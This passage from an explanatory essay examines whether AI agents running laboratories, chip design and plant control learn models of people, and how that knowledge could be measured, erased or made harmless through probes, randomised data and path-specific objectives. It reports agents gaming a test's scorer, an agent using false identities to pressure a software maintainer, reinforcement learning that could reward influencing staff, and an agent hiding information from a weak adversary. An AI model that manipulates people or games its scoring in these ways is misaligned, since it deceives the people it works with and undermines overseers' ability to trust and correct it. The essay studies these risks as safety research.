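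Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, an analysis for investors, argues that a measured property could give an "unambiguous verdict" without a human judge. This is plausible for something like electrical resistance, but much less so for identifying which compound a robot has made, as the dispute over A-Lab showed. Somebody still has to write the program that interprets the measurements, and a model rewarded by that program would learn whatever earns the reward. None of these accounts reports how well Periodic's models perform.

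Lila Sciences uses a similar loop. Its AI selects an experiment, robots carry it out, and the AI evaluates the result before choosing the next one. Reuters' *Amazon taps AI startup Lila Sciences to find new materials* reported in December 2026 that Amazon would spend up to $100 million on Lila's laboratories, partly to find ways of cooling data centres with less energy. Amazon's scientists will supply the ideas. Lila's chief executive says its models improve as they train on more laboratory data, but the report contains no measurements of this improvement.

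Independent assessments are more cautious. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) calls the evidence for the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States built AutoLabs, in which language-model agents turn a scientist's request into instructions for a robot. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the robot could fully execute two of the five test experiments, and that a person reviews each plan before it runs.

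Some laboratories use a language model mainly to draw on human knowledge. In *Synthesizing like a chemist*, Sheng, Torrisi and colleagues (2026) used one to extract chemists' practical know-how from published papers, while a Bayesian optimiser learned from the experiments. They made thin films of a previously unreported compound. Language models also help to move the equipment. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a robot controller trained first on web-scale images and text, then on laboratory tasks in simulation. Keeping pre-trained models out of a laboratory would therefore mean checking the robots' controllers as well as the software that chooses the experiments.

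### Language models in chip design and plant control

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. Other software tests each version, and AlphaEvolve builds on the ones that score best. DeepMind used it to try to reduce the area and power use of an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's TPUs without changing the circuit's results. Engineers had already heavily optimised the circuit. AlphaEvolve found a way to remove some unnecessary bits, TPU designers checked the change, and Google planned to include it in a future chip. However, DeepMind acknowledged that conventional software found the same improvement on its own at a later design stage, so AlphaEvolve's advantage was finding it earlier.

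AlphaEvolve's score, like AlphaChip's, comes from a program, so information about engineers would not directly raise it. But Gemini was trained on a great deal of engineers' code and their comments on each other's work, while AlphaChip has no model of engineers. A reviewer's approval is therefore a less independent check on a circuit from Gemini than on a layout from AlphaChip. Software that verifies that the old and new circuits always give the same output avoids this problem.

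There is less evidence about language models in plant control. In 2023, Song and colleagues at Microsoft had GPT-4 control the heating and cooling of a simulated building. At each step, GPT-4 received a description of the task, a few example decisions and the current readings, and replied with an action. It did about as well as controllers trained by reinforcement learning, although it had seen far fewer examples. The simulation had no operators who could override GPT-4, so the test could not show how it would have treated them.

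A language model can answer quickly enough to run a cooling plant, but it would be far too slow to replace a plasma controller like the one on TCV. In a tokamak, it would more likely recommend targets between shots or write the code for a faster controller. Physicists would then decide whether to accept its work, so a model of people would be more useful to it than to the controller that sets the voltages.

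### Does training on physical results remove what pre-training taught?

A language model that runs a laboratory or plant often gets no further training, so it keeps everything it learned about people in pre-training. Coscientist received its results as text and GPT-5 received its results as data files, and neither paper reports retraining the model on them. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a laboratory agent designed to store lessons from past experiments without changing the underlying model.

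Where developers do use reinforcement learning, they often reward the model for good results and penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With a common form of this penalty, the best new policy is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose pre-training has taught a model to choose a popular solvent 80 per cent of the time and an unusual one 20 per cent. The popular solvent gives a yield of 50 per cent, for a reward of 0.5, and the unusual one gives 60 per cent, for a reward of 0.6. If β is 0.1, the trained model chooses the better solvent only about 40 per cent of the time, so the chemists' habit largely survives. If β is 0.02, it chooses the better solvent 97 per cent of the time.

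Even the second model has changed only its choice of solvent. Its training never included the annoyed engineer's email, so it was never rewarded for predicting the next line less well. Its predictions could still get worse by accident, because the same network both chooses solvents and predicts text.

Two sets of experiments suggest that such losses are usually limited. In 2023, Jain and colleagues trained small models further on artificial tasks and examined the changes inside them. Abilities that seemed to have disappeared were usually still present, hidden by a small learned change, and a little more training brought them back. In 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with training on correct examples, using both language models and a robot controller. For the same improvement on a new task, reinforcement learning did less damage to the model's existing abilities.

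Neither group studied a model's knowledge of people, and neither trained a model on results from a real laboratory. Very long training on physical results might erode that knowledge. Silver and Sutton expect experience to eventually dwarf human data, but laboratories produce experience slowly. If each of the 29,527 mixtures at Ginkgo gave a result accurate to three digits, the results together would take up about as much space as 6,000 words of text. A small dataset can still change a model considerably, but it is unlikely to erase the model's knowledge of people.

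Periodic Labs' models are meant to learn from nature, but they probably still depend on human text. *Investing in Periodic Labs*, by a16z, one of the company's investors, contrasts the company's approach with training models on scientific text. It also says the models will read scientific papers, which they could hardly do without first learning from human text.

Training on physical results could even lead a model to make more use of what it has learned about people. If the results depended on what staff bought, repaired or approved, reinforcement learning would reward a model for influencing the staff, and a pre-trained model would already have learned some ways to do so. Training would not reward this influence if it used only measurements that staff cannot affect.

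### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Two reports from August 2026 show that language-model agents can behave in unwanted ways during technical work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents in a technical test seemed to be driven mainly by how the test's scorer worked. The UK AI Security Institute described an agent that used false identities to pressure a software maintainer.

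An agent can study a scorer without any model of people, so METR's finding has more to do with goals than with pre-trained knowledge of humans. The Institute's case is closer to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry, because an agent must know something about people to pressure one. However, both cases come from software, where an agent can often act on whatever it finds. GPT-5 at Ginkgo could run only experiments that fitted a fixed format, and its reports of high yields had to match a fluorescence reading.

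That difference is too small to justify dismissing the two cases. GPT-5 had internet access from the fourth round, and its notes influenced what staff bought. Smith and colleagues measured costs and yields, and found serious design errors in only two of 480 plates. They did not test what GPT-5 had inferred about the people who read its notes.

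## Can knowledge of people be measured and kept out, and what does that cost?

Before engineers can keep knowledge of people out of an agent, they need a way to tell how much it has. Kumar and Garrabrant described their worry about audits in terms of mutual information, which applies to any system whatever its design. For two quantities X and Z, it is

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

where H(X) is the entropy of X, or how uncertain X is beforehand, and H(X | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Z. If Z reveals the result of a fair coin toss, the mutual information is 1 bit. If Z has nothing to do with the toss, it is zero.

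The difficulty is that X has to vary, as the result of a coin flip does, but what people are like is the same in every training run. A comment under a 2021 post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, points out that developers can't repeat the whole training process in many worlds where humans are different.

A substitute considered in the comment is to have a second program, the adversary, try to extract facts about people from the system, and to penalise the system during training whenever the adversary succeeds. But an adversary trained to answer questions about people may learn the answers itself instead of extracting them from the system. Developers could prevent this by giving the adversary little time or computing power, though the system might then hide the information in a form that such a weak adversary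 can't read.

### A test with four operators

The measure does work for a fact about people that is random. Suppose four operators supervise a cooling plant, and a random draw determines who takes each shift. The draw has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and nobody tells the agent the result. On each shift, engineers record the agent's internal state, the numbers its neural network computes between receiving its readings and choosing its action. They then train a probe, a simple program that predicts one fact from those numbers, and test it on shifts not used in training.

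If the probe names the right operator 70 per cent of the time, a result called Fano's inequality shows how much information the internal state must contain. For k equally likely operators and a probe that is wrong a fraction p of the time,

I ≥ log₂ k − h(p) − p · log₂(k − 1)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Someone who has the probe's answer is still unsure whether it is right, which accounts for h(p), and if it is wrong, which of the other operators is on duty, which accounts for the last term. With k = 4 and p = 0.3, the bound is 2 − 0.88 − 0.48 = 0.64 bits. A probe that is right 25 per cent of the time, as a guess would be, gives a bound of zero.

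With 200 test shifts, the 70 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and at 64 per cent the bound falls to 0.49 bits. At three shifts a day, collecting those 200 would take a little over two months, and the engineers would need more shifts to train the probe. The random draw is essential because if one operator always worked nights, the probe could identify that operator from the agent's clock.

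The 0.64 bits might still be only a trace of people. If one operator likes cold rooms, the thermometer readings indicate when that operator is on duty, and an agent that merely copied its readings into its internal state would contain the same information. The engineers should therefore also train probes on the raw readings and on the internal state of an untrained network. If the probe on the trained agent does clearly better than both, training has made information about the operator easier to use. If the agent also chose different settings for different operators when all its current readings were the same, that would be stronger evidence of a behavioural model.

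The test detects only differences between the operators. If all four dislike warm rooms, the agent could have learned this perfectly and the probe would not detect it, because it is true on every shift. To fix this, the engineers could toss a coin each week to decide whether all the operators override at 26 °C or at 27 °C. A probe for that week's rule could then find up to 1 bit of information about how operators respond to the agent. Nobody seems to have published either test for a working plant.

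### Human concepts in a program that never saw a human game

Probes can easily mislead when the fact they look for is about the task rather than people. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They fed it positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the 16,384 numbers that came out of each of its network's 20 main layers. They trained linear probes, which can only add up weighted numbers, to predict chess concepts that people use, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

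They scored most of the probes by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. One probe predicted the overall evaluation of Stockfish 8, a chess program whose rules human experts wrote. It reached an r² above 0.75 halfway through the trained network. Probes also predicted many concepts better from AlphaZero's internal state than from the board position it received as input.

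AlphaZero can't have learned these concepts from people, because it never had any human games. It probably developed them because threats to the queen matter in chess no matter who is playing. Similarly, a probe that finds the concept of an overloaded chiller in a cooling agent would show that the agent and its engineers deal with the same machine, but not that the agent models the engineers. AlphaZero's concepts also overlap only partly with human ones. Probes failed for some human concepts, many of them about pawns, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people, which four of the world's top grandmasters then studied.

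One probe of AlphaZero's network could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. The network therefore seems to predict another player's moves, although it had only played against itself.

No layer of a network can contain more information about the board than the input did. McGrath and colleagues compare this to scrambling the pixels of a picture, which keeps the information but makes it much harder to use. A trained network does roughly the reverse, making information in the input easier to use, so the operator test has to compare the internal state with the raw readings.

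They also warn that a probe may detect something that merely tends to accompany a concept, and that it can't show whether the network uses the concept. Researchers could test this by altering the network's internal state and checking whether its chosen move changes. But the altered state might never occur in real play, and then the network's response would mean little.

### Predicting the moves people make

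Asking an agent to predict what people will do is a more direct test of whether it has a model of human behaviour. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports such a test of Leela, an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's design. The strongest version tested chose the same move as a human player up to 46 per cent of the time. Much of this agreement is presumably because good players and good programs both find good moves. A weaker version matched 40 per cent of moves whether the players were beginners or fairly strong, so it had learned nothing specific about how beginners play.

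The researchers then trained a similar network on human games instead of self-play, using 12 million games for each of nine skill levels. The programs, called Maia, matched up to 53 per cent of players' moves, and each did best on players close to the level it had been trained on. Some of the improvement came from other changes, since Maia also received the previous few moves and did not search ahead. But those changes can't explain why each version did best near its own level, so that pattern must come from the human games.

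*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version, Maia-3, matches 57.1 per cent of moves on a different set of games, compared with 51.6 per cent for the original Maia programs and 53.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is a general language model that was not built to predict chess players, though its training text presumably included many recorded games. The paper also reports that Maia-3's network design made Leela considerably stronger. A program with this design learns to predict people if it is trained on games between people, and to win if it is trained on a program's games against itself, so the design doesn't determine whether a program learns about people.

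Maia-3 is no longer the best predictor of human moves. The model in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), which also uses the time left on the players' clocks, beats it by 1.3 percentage points overall and by 4.9 points when players have almost run out of time. How people play under time pressure is a fact about people rather than chess, and a program that trains only by playing itself isn't rewarded for learning it.

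### Keeping people out of the training data

Chess suggests that training in a simulator can keep knowledge of people out of a very capable agent. Wichers's small experiments also support this, since the agents trained without simulated humans apparently learned no human preferences. The plasma controllers on TCV show that an agent trained in a simulator can also run a real machine.

But a chess simulator is perfect because the rules are the whole game, while a simulated plasma differs from a real one, as the mixed results on TCV showed. Engineers can correct a simulator with data from real experiments, but people chose those experiments. An agent trained without people may also be unprepared for the limits people set, as the controller for tearing instabilities was.

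Randomised experiments reduce the influence of people's choices on real data. In the invented archive of 200 plasma shots, low heating power looked dangerous because the team had used it mostly on fragile plasmas. If they had chosen the power for each shot by tossing a coin, 22.5 per cent of low-power shots and 35 per cent of high-power shots would have become unstable, and the records would have shown correctly that low power is safer. But about 50 fragile plasmas would have been heated at high power instead of 10. The better data would therefore have meant around six more unstable shots, about 57 or 58 instead of 51 or 52.

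The benefits of randomising sometimes outweigh the drawbacks. Jia and colleagues' random reactions and Google's random adjustments to fans and valves both trained better models than the existing records did. In these cases, the information about people mostly hindered training. But people still chose which amines to buy and how far the fans could safely be adjusted, so randomising within those limits doesn't remove the human choice of limits.

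### Testing whether a model depends on its sources

Engineers who have to use old records can at least check how much a model depends on who made those records. Blevins and Quigley found that a molecule's structure often reveals which research group published it. They recommend recording each item's source and training a second model on the source alone. If the second model does nearly as well as the main one, the main model's good results don't show that it has learned any chemistry.

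They also suggest author-disjoint tests, in which no author appears in both the training and the test data. A cooling company could similarly train a model on nine sites and test it on a tenth. If the model performs much worse there, it may have relied on the habits of particular staff. But the tenth site probably also has different chillers and weather, so the engineers would need to compare it with sites that have similar equipment but different operators.

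These tests take little compute but leave less data for training. In chemistry, keeping authors apart can waste a lot of data, because a paper with authors from two groups forces both groups' molecules onto the same side of the split between training and test data. Neither test removes anything from a model. Both are better at detecting reliance on particular people than on habits that everyone shares. If every chemist prefers the same solvent, a model that has learned this preference will do just as well on a new chemist's reactions.

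### Erasing what an agent has learned

Developers could instead try to remove information about people from an agent's internal state, for example with the adversary described in the comment under Christiano's post. In the four-operator plant, they could train the agent until a probe could identify the operator only 25 per cent of the time. The random draw solves one problem with this method, because the adversary can't have the answer in advance.

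A probe can miss information that is present in a system's internal state. Suppose two numbers in that state, each either 1 or −1, are equal when operator A is on duty and different when B is. A probe fitted by ordinary linear regression gives both numbers a weight of zero and can only guess, while a probe that multiplies them is right every time. Something similar may happen even when nobody tries to hide the information. McGrath and colleagues found that information about threats was easy to read in AlphaZero's early layers and much harder to read in later ones. They could not tell whether the network had discarded it or stored it in a more complicated form.

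Erasure can also remove information the agent needs. If the clearest sign of one operator is that the rooms are cold, an agent that loses every sign of that operator also loses track of the room temperature. This loss would be smallest when the operators leave few signs in the readings, which is also when there is least to erase.

### Removing the reason to influence people

A different approach is to let the agent know about people but give it no reason to influence them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) begins by identifying a "delicate" part of the environment, where a good reward is hard to write and an agent could easily do harm through manipulation. The paper's example is a person's political beliefs. In a plant, the delicate part might be the operators' trust in the agent.

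The agent then maximises only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate these effects, the training program sets the delicate part to the state it would have been in if the agent had taken some default action. In causal influence diagrams, this amounts to cutting the arrows from the agent's decision to the delicate part.

In one example, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. The new agent evaluates every plan as though the person will stay on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the new agent takes the short route, so it still responds to where the person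 is, but it has no reason to move them.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* also tests the method on the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' study of hidden incentives. The method slowed the change in users' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Their interests still changed because the simulated users came to like whatever they were shown, and even random recommendations had some effect. Removing an incentive to influence people makes them safer only if the agent's unintended influence is mostly harmless.

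The method can make a plant less efficient. In the earlier example with two operators, a warmer setting saved 40 kWh an hour but provoked overrides that used an average of 50. An agent that ignores its effect on overrides counts only the saving, so it chooses the warmer setting and the plant uses 10 kWh an hour more than with the cooler one. Safely interruptible algorithms can reduce efficiency in a similar way, because they also learn as though nobody will step in.

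Designers must also draw a correct diagram and be able to observe the delicate part, which is difficult when that part is a person's trust. Experiments alone cannot supply the numbers needed for effects that unfold over several steps, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. A simulation of how operators' trust develops is itself a human model, though it would be in the training program and not necessarily in the agent. Farquhar and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the delicate part stays as it is. This rougher method needs no simulation, but it becomes less accurate the faster operators change their minds.

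### Security through obscurity

Christiano doubted that hiding information about people was a good strategy. His post considers an AI trained to answer people's questions, which he worried would learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. He asked whether knowing less about humans would prevent this, since an AI that knew nothing about them would have no ready-made human model to use. But he thought some information would almost inevitably leak, because human artefacts reveal how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Training the AI to answer people's questions would also give it enough information to infer how they see the world.

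Christiano's more general objection is that this is "security through obscurity", which relies on an opponent not finding something out. A fixed set of facts has to stay hidden while the AI steadily gets better at working things out. He allowed that a moderate leak might be harmless and that he might return to the idea if other approaches failed, but he preferred methods that would still work if the AI had a good model of humans.

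The classifier that Blevins and Quigley trained is evidence for his point about leaks, although it had to be trained with the authors' names. Whether a leak becomes dangerous depends on how much the system can do with it. The plasma controller that Degrave and colleagues trained has no memory and doesn't learn during experiments, so it won't gradually infer who built the tokamak. A cooling controller that retrains every day is more concerning, especially if engineers keep adding sensors and lengthening its planning horizon. A probe that finds nothing this year might find something next year, so the engineers would have to repeat the operator test after each major change.

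Christiano's worry about hidden facts hardly applies to a laboratory run by a language model, because pre-training has already revealed them.

### Is an AI that knows only science worth building?

The most ambitious proposal for keeping out knowledge of people is "STEM AI", which Hubinger (2020) considers in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. It would be trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a network's internal workings, to check that its computation concerns nothing else. Besides offering the safety benefits that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped for, it might help cure major diseases.

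By the time of his 2021 debate with Shah, Garrabrant's main argument for this kind of system had shifted to oversight. He thought that, with perhaps 20 years of serious effort, overseers could notice when an AI meant to think only about physics starts thinking about people. If the AI is supposed to think about people, overseers have to distinguish honest attempts to understand people from attempts to manipulate them, and he saw no hope of doing that reliably.

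Plant controllers fit this argument fairly well. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested had so few readings and settings that engineers could list most of the information it might contain. But that is partly because the controller was small, rather than because its data left out people, and a larger system that dealt only with physics could be as hard to inspect as a language model. At Ginkgo, by contrast, overseers would face the problem that Garrabrant thought hopeless, because auditing GPT-5's notes would require them to distinguish notes meant to inform staff from notes meant to persuade them.

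Shah agreed that it is harder to oversee a system whose task is close to manipulation, but he was more optimistic about overseeing it. He thought developers would lose more by giving up human feedback on how an AI reasons. Without that feedback, they might have to let the system discover its own way of reasoning, through something like evolution, and it could arrive at one they don't understand. Garrabrant accepted this risk, but he thought it different in kind from the risk of manipulation and wasn't sure which was greater.

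Narrow controllers have worked with very little of this feedback. Engineers replaced it with limits on temperatures and voltages, and with measurements of the results. Outsiders can also check the results afterwards, as they did at A-Lab, without anyone training the system on their verdicts. People can therefore oversee an agent that has no model of humans, provided that it is acceptable to find mistakes late, which it often isn't in a chemical plant.

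Shah also argued that a system without human models would be less useful. He noted that each bit of information about what people want rules out half of the ways an AI could behave, so ten bits leave about one in a thousand. The most useful AI would have the most such information, but an AI with enough of it would understand people very well.

The evidence on this is divided. For a single, measurable task, people can supply the information as a few dozen numbers, and the ENEOS controller and Burger and colleagues' optimiser both succeeded this way. For broader work, developers have used systems that draw on a lot of human knowledge. Most of A-Lab's successes relied on published recipes, Coscientist was built on language models, and GPT-5, used at Ginkgo, is itself a language model. As of late 2026, no laboratory system of similar breadth seems to have learned without human text. This favours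 Shah, but not decisively. Without a comparison between GPT-5 and a conventional optimiser, nobody knows how much its human knowledge contributed. Developers may also have chosen language models because they were available, not because the alternative had failed.

Shah also thought that a physics-only system might be safer while it was only somewhat smarter than people. He worried that a far more intelligent one with goals of its own could seek more resources, discover that people controlled them and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever. No plant controller or laboratory optimiser comes close to testing Shah's concern.

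Hubinger also warns that even a system that never thinks about anything outside science could build another system that does. He adds that STEM AI "can't be used to do alignment work", because that work requires thinking about people, which STEM AI is supposed to avoid in order to be safe. It could therefore make powerful technology easier to build, including more advanced AI, without helping anyone make that AI safe. He suggests that work on whole-brain emulation, the simulation of an entire brain on a computer, might be a partial exception, though it is unclear how much this would help.

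Google's cooling system and AlphaChip already make it easier, on a small scale, to train large AI models, but neither helps align them. Alignment researchers can still learn from studying such systems, as they have from AlphaZero.
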